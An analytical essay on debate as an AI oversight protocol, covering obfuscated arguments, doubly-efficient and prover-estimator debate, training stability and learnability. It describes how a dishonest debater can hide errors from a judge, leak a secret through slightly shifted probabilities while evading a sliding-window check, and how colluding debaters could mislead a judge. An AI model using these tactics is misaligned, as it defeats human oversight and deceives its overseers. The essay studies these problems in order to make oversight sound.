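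The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a factoring challenge. A standard test quickly shows that the number is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She picks a number X so that, as far as either debater knows, the smallest prime factor is equally likely to be above or below X. She then claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none between X and RSA-2048 itself. If Bob could always tell which of these two claims was false, he could use this ability to factor the number.

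Alice can do the same with ordinary propositions. Suppose she has to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that might well be true, and asserts both that A is true and that if A is true, then F is true. Exactly one of these assertions is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. If neither debater knows whether A is true, neither knows which assertion is false.

She can then split each assertion again with two more uncertain statements, B and C:

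- 1a: if B, then A.
- 1b: if 1a holds, then A.
- 2a: if C, then "if A, then F".
- 2b: if 2a holds, then "if A, then F".

Assertions 1a and 1b together imply A, and 2a and 2b together imply that F follows from A. Again, exactly one of the four is false.

| Is A true? | What else matters | The false assertion |
|---|---|---|
| no | B is true | 1a |
| no | B is false | 1b |
| yes | C is true | 2a |
| yes | C is false | 2b |

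If each uncertain statement has an even chance of being true, each of the four assertions has a one-in-four chance of being the false one. After 20 rounds of splitting, there is one false assertion among about a million, and Alice knows no more than Bob about which one it is.

Not knowing where the error is protects Alice, because the debaters are copies of one model, and if she knew, Bob would probably know too. Cross-examination doesn't help Bob, because a copy of Alice can truthfully say that it believes each step is very likely correct, and it will answer consistently whenever he asks.

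### Why a judge can't reject every argument of this kind

The judge sees a long argument from Alice in which every step looks fine. Bob says that it must contain an error somewhere, but can't say where. A dishonest Bob can say the same about a correct argument, so the judge could wrongly penalize Alice by ruling against her until she offers an argument that Bob could search, even though that rule seems reasonable.

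Correct arguments can be just as long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano mapped out less than half of each of two honest arguments from their physics debates, and each already had around 30 claims. An error in any of many claims could have undermined the whole argument. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to favour the honest side at the end, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to ask.

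The honest argument may differ from the reasoning that led the expert to the answer. For example, a physicist may trust a shortcut because it has worked in hundreds of problems. In a debate, the physicist has to replace the shortcut with many small steps that a beginner can check, and may be no better than anyone else at finding an error in those steps.

In principle, an honest argument is different, because the debaters may understand the subject well enough to notice any error. Bob's failure to find one is then good evidence that the argument is correct, but the judge would have to know that the debaters understand the subject that well. In the RSA example, Bob might be able to explain that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring, so Barnes and Christiano don't expect that example to defeat debate in practice. In other cases, a debater may only be able to say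 that one approach feels cleaner than another.

One reader suggested making both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, so that Bob could quote any unsupported passage. Barnes agreed that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write down. She and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can do only polynomial work, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA. This class is like NP, except that the algorithm checking the proof may toss coins and has a small chance of error. MA is contained in PSPACE, and most theorists believe it is much smaller.

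Amplification has a similar weakness. A person can divide a question into subquestions that the model can't answer. Without expanding the whole tree, nobody can always distinguish such a division from one that leads to the right answer.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a successful debate partly by how much computation the honest debater needs. In a doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater must be able to win with a limited amount of computation, and the judge must need much less, even though the dishonest debater has no limit. This turns the slogan that lying should be harder than refuting a lie into a provable condition.

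An oracle represents human judgement, and both the judge and the debaters can query it. A debater's query stands for predicting what a person would say, based on what the debater learned in training, so only the judge's queries take up people's time.

The basic protocol applies the single-step challenge from the previous section to a computation that consults people. Alice's full record of the computation includes the answers she predicts people would give. The judge asks a person at most one question to check the step that Bob names.

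Bob no longer has to guess where the error is. If the computation has a million steps, he can find the error by carrying out about a million steps himself. In the earlier examples, he could not find the false half because he lacked the computing power to run the whole computation. Halving did not cause the problem, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a similar theorem for halving debates.

The table gives the resources needed for a computation that takes T steps, uses S bits of memory and relies on people's answers to questions of length ℓ. K measures how sensitive the result is to small changes in those answers. The entries omit constant factors.

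| Protocol | Each honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| halving | T log T | S log T | a fixed number |
| full record | T log T | ℓ log T | a fixed number |
| full record, noisy judgement | K² T log T | K² + ℓ log T | K² |

The last row is the protocol described earlier for noisy simulations. The honest side wins with probability at least 3/5. A majority vote over about 130 independent debates would reduce the chance of a wrong verdict to about 1%.

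The stability condition limits sensitivity to K. Every computation of T steps meets this condition if K is about as large as T, but then K² is far larger than T, and asking people about every step would take less work. To save the judge work, K must be well below the square root of T, which means well below 1,000 for a million steps.

The condition excludes some of the tasks that most need careful checking. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if people approve each of its 1,000 passages. A small increase in every passage's chance of failing can raise the contract's chance of failing by up to 1,000 times as much. K is therefore about 1,000, and the theorem allows for a million human judgements or more, although one person could judge every passage with only 1,000. If people's answers are fixed, Bob names the bad passage and the judge asks only about that one.

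### Debating a proposed solution

Both versions also work when Alice has to find a solution as well as defend it. She first states the solution, called a witness, and she and Bob then debate the computation that checks it. In the earlier caffeine example, if the researcher doesn't say how to review the studies, Alice proposes a plan and justifies each part of it. The computation checks her justification and then carries out the plan, and Bob can challenge any step of either.

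The resource requirements are essentially the same as before, but they exclude the work of finding the witness, which the theorem assumes an honest Alice already has. If Alice falsely claims that a solution exists, any witness she offers fails the check, and Bob can find the failing step by running the check himself.

With a witness, the theorems cover problems whose yes-answers have a proof that people could check in a polynomial number of steps. This class is NP with human judgement as an oracle or, when judgement is noisy, MA. Without a witness, the theorems cover only problems that people could settle by following a written procedure of polynomial length. In the model used for the PSPACE theorem, a polynomial-time judge could follow that procedure without any debaters.

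The main gain is therefore that fewer human judgements are needed. Someone who would have had to review a million steps reviews one. Alice still can't justify her answers to many PSPACE problems, such as who wins a turn-limited game of Go from a given position on a large board. A complete justification would have to answer every possible line of play, and it would be far too long for her to write out. Chen and colleagues obtain similar savings with a single prover for robust computations, again only for those the prover can carry out.

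### When the version people can check is too long

A model may also be able to answer a question correctly without being able to write out a justification that people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the same work, considers a model that has learned efficient shortcuts from an enormous amount of data. Theorists widely accept that one kind of computer can simulate another with a polynomial slowdown, so the model's reasoning should have a version in steps that people can judge. But even a polynomial slowdown can be too large to be practical. If the model needs a million steps and the version people can judge needs the square of that, Alice would have to write out a trillion steps.

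She could try expanding only the step Bob disputes. She first writes out her own million steps, some of which people can't judge. Bob picks one, she expands it into a million steps that people can judge, and he picks one of those. The debaters then write two million steps instead of a trillion, and more levels would save even more.

Obfuscated arguments defeat this plan. Alice can fill her first record with questions that neither debater can answer, and give an answer to each so that exactly one is wrong. Bob doesn't know which to pick, so he would have to expand them all to be sure of finding the error.

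The post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can solve problems of the kind she relies on. He makes up a related problem whose answer he already knows. In the RSA example, he could multiply two large primes he has chosen and ask Alice whether the smaller one is above or below some X. If she can't say, he has shown that her argument rests on questions she can't answer. But Bob must be able to construct a convincingly similar problem with a known answer, and the post reports that the idea works in some cases and fails in others.

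### Paying Alice to expose Bob's bad estimates

A code reviewer can distrust a program without knowing what is wrong with it. If a programmer puts all the logic for a task into one giant function, it is probably full of bugs, though even the programmer may not know where. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) introduces a debate in which this kind of suspicion is enough for Bob to win.

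Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator. Alice states an answer to the question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into a small number of subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
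4. If his new estimates disagree with his old one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains and he loses. If they disagree in the other direction, she loses and he gains.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the next round is about that.

Suppose Bob gave a claim a probability of 90%, but his new estimates for its subclaims imply only 60%. Alice gains in proportion to the 30-point difference if she said "too high", and loses the same amount if she said "too low". If she said "about right", neither debater gains or loses anything. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new estimates.

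In the original debate, Bob chose where to look next, so he had to know where the error was. Here Alice chooses, and she gains only if she can tell in which direction Bob is wrong.

Consider an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, one of which is false. Bob says that exactly one is false and that all ten are equally likely to be it, so each has a 90% chance of being true. This is consistent with his view that the main claim is false. Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. If the debate ends there, nine times out of ten she is right and gains a tenth of a point, and one time out of ten she has picked the false subclaim and loses nine-tenths, so on average she gains nothing. If she splits the subclaim again in the same way, Bob can spread his doubt over the next ten, and she still gains nothing on average.

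At the start, Alice also receives a payment that depends on how probable Bob thinks her answer is. An honest Bob thinks a false answer is improbable, so if Alice lies, she earns little from this payment either.

### How an honest Alice wins, and why her argument must be stable

Suppose Alice's answer is true and Bob says that it is probably false. To stay consistent, he must also assign too low a probability to some of her subclaims. Alice picks the one whose probability is furthest off, and the same thing happens one level down. Eventually Bob must either contradict himself or reach a claim that people judge directly, and Alice wins in both cases.

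This only works if Bob's error can't shrink as the debate goes on. Suppose Alice's argument needs all of 100 subclaims to be true. Bob can say that exactly one is false but that he doesn't know which, so he gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true and the main claim no chance. If all 100 are in fact true, he is completely wrong about the main claim but off by only one percentage point on each subclaim. The same answer protects an honest Bob from an obfuscated argument.

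Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest argument to be ρ-stable. Suppose each subclaim is assigned the wrong truth value with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the main claim is then wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors in the subclaims are correlated.

If Alice offers three true pieces of evidence and any two are enough, ρ is 1.5. The expected number of errors is at most 3ε and it takes two errors to change the result, so the result changes with probability at most 1.5ε. If all three have to be true, a single error changes the result, so ρ is 3. The paper's example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

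The payments grow by a factor of ρ each round. Stability means that Bob's error can shrink by at most a factor of ρ at each level unless he contradicts himself. He therefore ends up losing at least as much as he gained earlier by lying.

### What the theorem guarantees, and at what cost

The theorem covers questions whose answers, whether yes or no, have proofs that people could check in polynomial time. If an honest Alice's argument is stable and she can answer every subclaim correctly, she can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any Bob, where d is the number of levels of splitting. If she answers only a fraction f of questions correctly, some Bob of limited size can hold her average payoff to f/ρᵈ⁺¹ plus a small amount η. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly if η is small enough.

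Bob's guarantee doesn't require Alice's argument to be stable, so she gains nothing by making an unstable argument for a false answer. However, she may also lose with an unstable argument for a true answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety.

The result depends heavily on ρ, as a comparison of two arguments shows. In both, each claim splits into three subclaims at each of ten levels, giving 59,049 claims at the bottom.

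| How each claim follows from its three subclaims | ρ | Honest Alice's guaranteed payoff | Debates needed for a useful training signal, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| any two are enough | 1.5 | 1/86 | 58 |
| all three must be true | 3 | 1/177,147 | 59,049 |

In the second case, the protocol does no better than letting Bob pick subclaims at random. The halving debate at the start of this section is the same kind of case. Both halves of a computation have to be correct, so ρ is 2. Over 20 levels, the guaranteed payoff shrinks to about one in two million.

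The theorem also limits how much extra computation Bob needs. If each claim has q subclaims and the question has length n, he needs a circuit whose size grows as q × 2³ᑫ × n × d²/η², where each gate may call Alice's strategy. The size is exponential in q because Bob has to assign a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims, so q has to stay small.

The bound is still large. Guaranteeing that Alice is right on 95% of questions in the first row of the table requires an η of about 1/8,650. Even without n and the constant factors, the formula then gives more than ten trillion, compared with 59,049 claims in the full argument. The savings appear only for much larger arguments. A trained Bob might need far less than this upper limit, but the theorem doesn't establish how much less.

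The proof also doesn't provide a way to build Bob. It starts with a Bob who assigns equal probability to every combination. Whenever Alice could tell his estimates from the truth, the proof adjusts them slightly, and it shows that these adjustments can't go on for long. But each adjustment requires knowing the truth, which would take exponential computation to find. The proof therefore establishes that a fairly small Bob exists, but training would have to find him some other way.

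The 2026 version also corrects an error in the main theorem. The theorem was wrong in the original June 2025 version because the stability condition used the conditional probability of each subclaim given the ones before it. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the mistake and repaired the proof by using each subclaim's overall probability instead.

### Whether this solves the original problem

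In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, posted on the AI Alignment Forum, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the first version of the protocol and noted that they had not settled whether most questions have stable arguments. Barnes replied that she was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change people's minds much about how serious a problem obfuscated arguments are. She thought the protocol didn't solve the examples from her 2020 post with Christiano.

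Jacob Pfau, a researcher at UK AISI, asked why not, since Bob can now defeat a false argument without finding the flaw. Barnes answered that a judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She said the difficulty, described in the 2020 post, was telling obfuscated arguments from honest ones that are just as long and fragile. As she understood the stability condition, it excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct.

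The corrected theorem does allow such arguments, but with a ρ so large that Alice's payoff almost disappears, so Barnes's objection still applies in practice. There is little disagreement on her central point. Irving agreed with her first comment and hoped for more experiments with people and for data sets designed to bring out obfuscated arguments. He thought most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* still lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things a debate-based safety argument would need.

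Barnes saw two ways forward. The first was that the problem might be rare, because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct or because most of what models know has a short and stable justification. She acknowledged that the honest debaters in her own experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. The second was that someone might find a protocol that detects whether the debaters would notice an error if there were one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and prover-estimator debate for subclaims that rest on uncertain evidence.

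Another reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theorem assumes they have the same knowledge and methods, as two copies of one model would. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes a first attempt to train models with this protocol, using language models with one to eight billion parameters and multiple-choice questions about long texts. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear improvement, and training hardly changed the prover. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim it was meant to split, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level.

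Guan and Hou don't regard this as a refutation of the theory, though they blame both the size of their models and a mismatch between the theory's incentives and how models learn. They trained the estimator directly on the correct labels for subclaims instead of using the payments the theorem requires. They also kept the debates shallow and included no deliberately obfuscated arguments, so the protocol's main purpose remains untested.

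## Whether training produces the optimal play the theorems assume

Guan and Hou's prover and estimator barely changed during training, so their experiment showed little about how the two would behave if they played well. The theorems about debate and question trees describe only equilibrium play and assume that training reaches it.

### An argument from what physical machines can do

A reader of Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* argued in the comments that training can't arrive there, because no machine could play the equilibrium:

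1. No physical machine can solve problems outside P.
2. At equilibrium, debate, HCH, market making and recursive reward modelling would solve problems outside P.
3. So no physical machine can carry out the equilibrium strategies of these proposals.
4. The existing arguments that the proposals are safe are about those strategies.
5. So if we trained real systems this way, the existing arguments would not show that the results were safe.

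Steps 1, 2 and 4 are premises, and the other two follow from them. Another reader objected to the first premise because ordinary computers routinely solve small instances of problems outside P. The premise was meant to describe what machines can do in practice. A more exact version would be that no machine solves every instance of such a problem in polynomial time.

That version is plausible but not proven for PSPACE, which might still equal P. For NEXP, the mathematical half is proven, and only the physical half is open. *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* surveys physical systems proposed as shortcuts, including soap bubbles, folding proteins, quantum computers and time travel. Aaronson, who wrote it, doesn't believe that any of them will solve NP-complete problems efficiently. Quantum computers may solve somewhat more problems in polynomial time than ordinary computers can, because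 they can factor large numbers that fast and no known ordinary algorithm can. But every problem they can solve in polynomial time is in PSPACE, and most theorists think these problems fall well short of the whole class.

In amplification, the difficulty would appear during training. The person H consults the model M while answering, and the proofs count each consultation as a single step. If M had to solve PSPACE problems, H might wait longer than the age of the universe for a reply.

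One reply was that the complexity classes are an analogy, in which P stands for whatever people can do unaided. On that reading, the first premise says that we can't build machines that solve problems people can't, which is much less plausible. The critic answered that Hubinger's post seemed to mean the classes literally. In that case, if people can solve everything in P and machines can solve nothing outside P, no machine could ever outdo a person. The defender conceded the problem and gave up the assumption that people can solve everything in P.

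The defender also said that trained models would not be optimal, but that it's still useful to know what optimal ones would do. Engineers have more faith in a learning algorithm if someone has proved that it converges under ideal conditions, even though they will never run it under them. The critic could accept all of this, because he concluded only that the safety arguments don't automatically carry over to trained models.

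Hubinger agreed with that conclusion too, but he rejected the critic's further claim that it is bad news to learn that a proposal could solve a very large class of problems. The critic thought a high place on Hubinger's list counts against a proposal, because its equilibrium is further from anything we could build. Hubinger thought a high place only meant that someone has to find guarantees that also hold away from equilibrium.

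The critic's logic seems right, but the argument rules out only a machine that plays optimally on every question of every length. A trained system just has to play well on the questions people ask, and some of those may be easy even if the general problem is hard. Doubly-efficient debate avoids the second premise by keeping the honest side's work polynomial, but this excludes most of PSPACE.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* starts from nearly the same premise but concludes that a theory of debate should explain how the debaters learn, because what sets AI systems apart may be what they have learned. If a Turing machine, perhaps a quantum one, can efficiently simulate any computer we could build, an AI system is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, however far it surpasses people. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, seems to solve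 such a problem, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature.

### Play that is close to optimal

Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that properties that hold at optimal play might fail when play is only close to optimal, that training two systems against each other might be unstable, and that one debater might be stronger than the other.

Simple arithmetic shows how much the first and third of these could matter. In the formula game, one bad move can turn a won position into a lost one. Suppose Alice and Bob alternate moves, and a debater in a winning position has a small probability of making such a mistake on each move. After a mistake, the opponent holds the winning position and may lose it in the same way.

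| Moves in the debate | Alice's error rate | Bob's error rate | Alice wins when she is right | Alice wins when she is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 68% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 5% | 1% | 21% | 16% |

In the second row, both debaters choose correctly 99% of the time, yet the verdict is no better than a coin toss. In the last row, the verdict depends mostly on which debater is stronger and very little on the truth. This model is harsh, because many real debates offer several good arguments for the right answer, so a debater can make one mistake and still win. But the proof that debate reaches PSPACE uses the kind of game in which a single mistake can lose the debate.

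Using two copies of one model makes the debaters equally skilled, but as obfuscated arguments show, it doesn't make their tasks equally hard.

Training can also be unstable. Suppose Alice can defend a false claim with either of two arguments, each of which has a simple rebuttal. If Bob trains only against the current Alice, he learns to rebut the argument she is using and may forget the other rebuttal. Alice then switches arguments and Bob has to relearn. This could continue indefinitely, with each improving against the current opponent but Bob never able to rebut both arguments at the same time.

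No-regret learning, a method from game theory, is a partial remedy. A strategy has no regret if, over many rounds, its average result becomes as good as that of the best fixed strategy chosen with hindsight. When two players with opposed goals both learn this way, the average of their play over time converges to an equilibrium. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2024) and *The Hidden Game Problem* (2025) give efficient methods of this kind for debate, according to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*.

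However, the guarantee applies only to the average over all the versions of a debater that training produced. A developer could use it by picking one of those versions at random, but it doesn't cover the last version, which a developer would normally keep. The methods also rely on a procedure that searches the enormous space of arguments for a good one, so part of the computational difficulty remains in that procedure. Both works assume that the answer at equilibrium is correct.

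### Other ways of winning besides honesty

A theorem may show that an honest debater can win, but even if training produces optimal play, training a system to win favors honesty only if no dishonest strategy does equally well.

Holland and colleagues study this gap with a framework they call strategic interactive oversight, or SIO. It gives each debater two objectives. The task objective is what the rules reward, such as winning. The latent objective is anything else the debater might bring about through what it says. If Φ measures success at the task and Ψ measures the latent objective, the debater maximises

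Φ + λΨ

where λ is how much the latent objective matters to it. Suppose honest play wins 90% of debates, and a slanted way of playing wins 89% and raises Ψ by 1. The slanted way is better for the debater as soon as λ exceeds 0.01. If the two ways win equally often, any λ above zero is enough.

Slanted play doesn't require false statements. In one example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and it is. Alice can choose among many true pieces of evidence to prove this, and she picks those that also suggest someone neglected the bridge's maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict but also comes to believe there was neglect, which nobody examined.

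Holland and colleagues work out how much information Alice can leak by slightly shifting the probabilities she states in doubly-efficient debate for noisy judgement. Alice knows a secret bit unrelated to the question. She adds a tiny amount Δ to every probability if the bit is 1 and subtracts it if the bit is 0. If the computation is as insensitive as possible to small errors in the probabilities (K = 1), Bob can't reliably win a challenge unless one of the probabilities is off by about 1/600.

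The shift hardly affects who wins as long as Δ is below 1/2,400. If the computation outputs yes 90% of the time, Alice wins between 88.7% and 91.3% of debates against an honest Bob, with or without the shift. But the transcript's information about the secret bit grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of rounds, until it reaches a fixed share of the total information about the bit. For the largest shift allowed, this product reaches 1 after about six million rounds.

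None of this counts as a failure under Hubinger's definition, which requires only correct answers and does not otherwise restrict how a model chooses its arguments.

The sliding-window check on Alice's reports limits this. With a window of 10,000 rounds, a steady shift of 1/15,000 or more leaves her at most a 1-in-150 chance of winning, while an honest Alice still wins at least 60% of debates when she is right. A smaller shift may still pass the check, but it would take more than 200 million rounds to reach the same level. The judge has to examine the whole window when Bob objects, which adds back some of the work that debate was meant to save.

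The check averages the errors, so it catches only a bias in one direction. Alice could agree with someone beforehand on a pattern of shifting up in some rounds and down in others, and the average would look normal. Holland and colleagues claim only to limit the one strategy they analyse. They also assume that Alice has something to gain from revealing the secret. Whether training would give a debater such an aim is an empirical question that the theorems don't address.

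### Learning what the judge will accept

In all these results, the debaters know how the judge decides. A real debater has to learn this during training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* models that process as a series of rounds. In each round, a new question arrives, Alice proposes an answer, she and Bob argue, and the judge announces a verdict. The debaters know a list of possible judges, each with its own set of right answers, and one of them is the real judge. They see only the verdict and never learn whether Alice's answer was right. A bad argument can lead to a wrong verdict even when the judge makes no error.

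The measure of success is the number of rounds in which Alice's answer is wrong, so it matters what each debater tries to achieve. If Bob tries to minimise the number of debates he loses in the worst case, all his strategies are equally good, including useless ones. This is because in the worst case Alice gives the right answer with an irrefutable argument every time, and Bob loses every debate whatever he says.

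A small example shows the harm this can do. Alice and Bob repeatedly debate the same yes-or-no question. Alice can use a sound argument, which leads the judge to the right answer whatever Bob replies, or another argument, after which the judge adopts whichever answer Bob's reply supports. She starts with a random answer and a random argument, and changes them only when she loses.

Suppose Bob always supports Alice's answer. One time in four, she starts with the wrong answer and the unsound argument. The judge then agrees with her in every round, so she never changes either one and is always wrong. Over 1,000 rounds, she makes at least 250 mistakes on average. If Bob always opposes her instead, she loses with every combination except the right answer and the sound argument, and she finds that combination after losing 1.5 debates on average.

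The paper therefore measures Bob by regret, which here means the number of debates he lost minus the number he could not have won. Alice could have won every debate had she known the judge, so her regret is the number she lost. The number of wrong answers is at most the sum of the two regrets. Exactly one debater loses each round, so the two regrets add up to the number of rounds minus those Bob could not have won. In those rounds Alice was irrefutable, and therefore right, so the sum still counts every round in which she could have been wrong.

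### Opponents who fail where partners succeed

Even with regret as the measure, opposed debaters can do badly on a problem that cooperating debaters find trivial. Suppose one special question has an unknown answer, yes or no, and the judge gives the right verdict on it whatever anyone argues. There are also infinitely many numbered questions, and everybody knows the answer to each is no. For every numbered question, one of two arguments is sound, but nothing indicates which. If Alice picks the sound one, the judge says no; otherwise, the verdict depends on Bob.

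| Alice's argument on a numbered question | Bob argues for no | Bob argues for yes |
|---|---|---|
| sound | no | no |
| unsound | no | yes |

Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. They answer no to every numbered question, and the first time the special question comes up, they learn its answer from the verdict.

If the debaters are opponents, Alice may face a new numbered question every round. She answers correctly each time but has to guess which argument is sound. Bob always argues for yes, so she loses half her debates on average. Her worst-case regret is at least half the number of rounds, whatever strategy she uses.

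Suppose Alice answers the special question by tossing a coin each time and never learns from the verdicts. She loses half of those debates, which is no worse than she would do on new numbered questions. Her worst-case regret is still half the number of rounds, so she is playing optimally by this measure. But if the environment asks only the special question, she gives about 500 wrong answers in 1,000 rounds, compared with at most one for the cooperating pair.

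*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* describes this as a case in which learning is impossible for adversarial debaters, but its proof shows only that one optimal pair of opponents fails. Another Alice could toss a coin only the first time the special question comes up and then repeat the judge's verdict. Her worst-case regret would be the same, and she would make at most one mistake. The problem is that a worst-case standard doesn't distinguish between these two debaters. Ordinary training rewards average results on the questions that come up, so it would favour the Alice who remembers.

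Better memory doesn't solve the problem in the numbered questions. Alice always answers correctly but loses half the time, because the judge can recognise a correct answer only from an argument that Alice cannot find. Training a system on these verdicts would penalise it for half of its correct answers.

The paper suggests that training with cooperating debaters may be a promising and neglected approach. But its debaters share the goal of giving as few wrong answers as possible, and debate was meant to train systems that we can't assume have this goal. Two debaters with a different shared goal could mislead the judge together, with no opponent to object.

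### How many mistakes learning takes

For cooperating debaters, the paper gives an exact measure of difficulty, the debate learning dimension. We can find it through a game against an environment that maximizes the number of times the debaters are wrong. In each round, the environment picks a question, the debaters pick an answer and a complete debate, and the environment picks the verdict. The only constraint is that at least one judge on the list must agree with all the verdicts so far.

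When the game stops, the environment chooses the judge under which the debaters made the most mistakes, among those still consistent with the verdicts. The dimension d is the largest number of mistakes the environment can guarantee, however well the debaters play. If the debaters make no random choices, d is also the smallest limit on their mistakes that they can guarantee. If d is infinite, they can't learn the problem with a limited number of mistakes.

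In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the correct answer after each guess, so it knows its past mistakes and only has to plan for future ones. Here, the debaters don't know how many mistakes they have made, so they have to keep a separate count for each set of answers that might still be right and choose moves that keep all the counts low.

One example with d = 5 uses an archive of 20 documents. In every round, the question is whether a certain event took place. If it did, exactly one of the documents proves it. Alice and Bob can each show the judge one document per round. The judge says yes only after seeing the proof, so a yes verdict is always correct, but a no verdict may only mean that they showed the wrong documents.

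The debaters can go through the archive in ten rounds, two documents at a time. Until they know the answer, they can alternate between yes and no, which limits them to five mistakes whichever answer is correct. With 4d documents, the same method takes 2d rounds and leads to at most d mistakes.

### What wrong verdicts do to learning

Suppose the judge may give up to k wrong verdicts, and they come where they do the most damage. In the archive, the judge could overlook the proof the first k times the debaters present it, so they have to show every document k + 1 times to be certain that the judge recognizes the proof.

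With 20 documents and k = 10, this takes 110 rounds instead of ten. If they keep alternating their answers, they may make 55 mistakes instead of five. Better methods can reduce the number of mistakes but not its rate of growth. The paper proves that for every d there is a problem like this one on which any learner, even a randomised one, can be forced to make on the order of d × k mistakes.

It also proves that cooperating debaters never need to do much worse. They can run 4k copies of the best learner for a reliable judge and propose the answer that most copies favour. A randomly picked copy chooses the arguments, and only that copy receives the verdict. At most k copies can receive a wrong verdict, so at least 3k remain reliable, and each reliable copy makes at most d mistakes.

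Whenever the majority is wrong, at least 2k copies are wrong, and at least k of these are reliable. The copy picked at random therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of being a reliable copy that is using up one of its d mistakes. The copies have at most 4kd such mistakes to use up in total, so the majority is wrong at most 16kd times on average.

Ordinary online learning handles errors far better. If k of the revealed answers are wrong, a good learner makes about k mistakes plus a number that grows only with the square root of k. Over a long series of questions, its error rate approaches the share of wrong answers it receives. Leaving out constant factors, 10,000 wrong answers on a problem of dimension 5 might lead to 10,000 mistakes plus a few hundred more, while 10,000 wrong verdicts in a debate could lead to around 50,000.

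In another example from the paper, wrong verdicts remove all the information about the right answer. The answer to every question is the same, and each question has four possible debates, three of which lead to the right verdict. Debaters who argue at random and propose whichever answer most verdicts have supported make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. But if the judge gives the wrong verdict in a random third of the rounds, whatever the debaters say, the chance of a right verdict is two-thirds times three-quarters, or one half. The verdicts are then no more informative than fair coin flips, so every method of learning from them is wrong half the time.

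These lower bounds depend on how the judge's errors are distributed. If the judge overlooked the proof in the archive at random one time in ten, showing each document twice would reduce the risk of missing it to 1% and add only ten rounds. The debaters in the theorem cooperate and do nothing to make the judge err, but in an opposed debate one side gains from every proof the judge overlooks. In the July 2026 training experiment, the critic learned to make the judge reject correct solutions.
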